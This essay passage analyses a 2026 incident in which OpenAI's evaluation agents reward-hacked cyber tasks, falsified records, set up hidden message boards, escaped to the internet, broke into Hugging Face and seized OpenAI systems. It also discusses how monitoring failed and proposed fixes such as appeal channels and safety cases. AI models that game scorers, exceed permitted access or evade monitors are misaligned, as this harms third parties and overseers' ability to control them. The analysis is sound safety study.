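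OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task. This would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's scorer checked nothing else. But the agents had read a paper about the benchmark and assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore looked for ways to falsify their records or tamper with the scoring, and eventually broke into Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

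The real scorer had a simple loophole, and most of the harm came from attempts to get past a check that didn't exist. Adding that check, the obvious patch, would probably not have prevented the attack, since the agents were already acting as if it were there.

OpenAI's account of the preceding weeks includes several chances to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
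| 12–13 May | Began leaving one another messages during training | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | A team noticed messages and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network during an evaluation | Staff traced an alert to the evaluation but let it continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the shared service, after taking control of it | Rebuilt the service and blocked the routes it had found |
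| 8 July | Found another way out and set up a new message board | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Unaware of the attack |
| 19–20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the evaluation and linked the agents to the attack |

OpenAI therefore took nine days to connect its agents with the attack, and about ten weeks to recognise the importance of the messages that made it possible. The agents discussed cheating openly in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and the failure was visible for weeks to anyone who read the right records. About 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified actions, but these were meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

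Understanding the failure was harder. The staff who responded on 27 June knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't grasped this in early July. They treated the damage as a security fault and repaired it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet within two days of the repair. Some of them came from a model that had trained while the earlier message board was in use, and blocking the old routes didn't change what that model had learned.

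OpenAI later found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the answer and received a positive reward. Cheating of this kind and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. OpenAI adds that users sometimes want shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable ones from cheating.

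The two reports still disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, because many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. Keeping answers off the internet would help if the agents were looking for solutions, but not if they were trying to satisfy an imagined check on a task they couldn't do.

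The outside investigators could not determine how the behaviour arose, because training was outside their agreed scope and they couldn't run the model mainly responsible. Commenters discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticised these limits and OpenAI's right to remove material from the report. The investigators had already said in the report that they stood by their conclusions and that OpenAI had been forthcoming with data.

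The companies survived this failure. Hugging Face, the victim, ended the attack by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI, the developer, to investigate. But on 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Retraining or deleting the first model would not have prevented that.

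### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it, and locked away its copies. It also withdrew ExploitGym and later replaced or restricted the shared services that agents could reach. High-risk code must now run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. BenchJack's audits had already suggested that scoring is easier to secure when agents are separated from evaluators, but the July incident shows that a service they share can undo the separation.

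The company also extended its automatic monitoring of chains of thought to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its most advanced models. The most serious alerts reach staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. A rule like this might have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, when staff had an alert and a fairly accurate explanation of it but no instruction to treat it as serious.

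OpenAI also plans to change the reward by using more reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour throughout reinforcement learning, and to set thresholds for stopping a run. This addresses the cause more directly than another network restriction would, but it brings back Wentworth's problem. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that if training rewards finished tasks and penalises detected hacks, the highest-scoring behaviour is a hack that the monitor misses.

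Impossible tasks make this worse. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of hacks and reduces their reward to zero. An honest attempt at an impossible task also earns zero, while a hack earns 0.1 on average, all from the hacks the monitor misses. Penalising each detected hack by more than about 0.11 would remove this average advantage, but training could still favour the hacks that usually escape.

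eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. A pause gives people time to understand a failure before training reinforces it further. It works only while the developer can still stop the system and is willing to accept the delay.

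The incident was not unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users didn't want, escaped from the environments meant to contain them or made up results. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with the ability to run the models and analyse their training data. Christiano hoped developers would learn from smaller failures like these. So far the cases have given developers plenty of warning, but there is much less evidence that developers can identify the cause in time.

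### Letting an agent report an impossible task

Millidge, who doubts that people can supply enough information for a reward to withstand unlimited optimisation, proposed after the incident that an agent should be able to stop and appeal if it considers its task impossible. The agent would have to provide checkable evidence, such as proof that a file is missing, or ask the precise question whose answer would let it continue. A separate verifier would judge the appeal and pass difficult cases to more expensive verifiers, and finally to a person.

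The agent would also state the probability p that its appeal will succeed, and lose

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose an appeal really has a 20 percent chance. An agent that claims to be certain loses 0.8 on average, while one that gives 20 percent loses only 0.16. Honest estimates therefore lose least, and exaggerating doesn't pay. If the verifier upholds the appeal, the developers discard the attempt, so an impossible task no longer trains the model to cheat.

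An agent might also avoid this penalty by never appealing. Millidge would have developers sometimes force an appeal at a random point, to see whether the agent privately rates its chances highly. They would also plant some tasks they know to be impossible. He would let agents appeal against a faulty verifier in the same way.

The proposal fits the early failures in OpenAI's training well. The first messages in May came from an agent that needed a file that was missing, which an outside check could have confirmed in seconds. The proposal is more difficult to apply to ExploitGym, because proving that nobody can exploit a weakness may be harder than exploiting one. But appeals can be informative even without proof. If most agents given the same task report that it is almost certainly impossible, a developer has good reason to examine it, and 198 tasks are few enough for people to review.

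If an attempt is discarded after an appeal, the agent gets no reward, so an agent that only maximises its score will still choose a hack with a reasonable chance of success. The appeal channel removes a reason to cheat for models inclined to do the task properly, but other models still need monitoring.

### Making the case before training

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. Requiring the argument before training would cover harm that happens long before any release. The main model involved in the harm in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

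This reverses the order of patching, because developers have to explain why a run will be safe before they see what it does. No other order is possible for the kind of system that worries Yudkowsky. But most of the evidence will still come from weaker systems or from tests of individual safeguards.

Such an argument can fail when safeguards are less independent than it assumes. Suppose three controls each fail against one agent in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail against one agent in a million, and an evaluation with 20,000 agents has about a 2 percent chance of an escape. But if all three controls depend on the same service, a single flaw in it could defeat them together, and agents that exchange messages could then all escape the same way.

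A safety case for the evaluations that resumed on 7 July could have cited the repairs of the previous two days, and a reviewer might reasonably have accepted it. To find the weakness in the argument, the reviewer would have had to ask whether the models had already learned to look for ways out. OpenAI's training records contained evidence that they had, but the company found it only in a review after the break-in.
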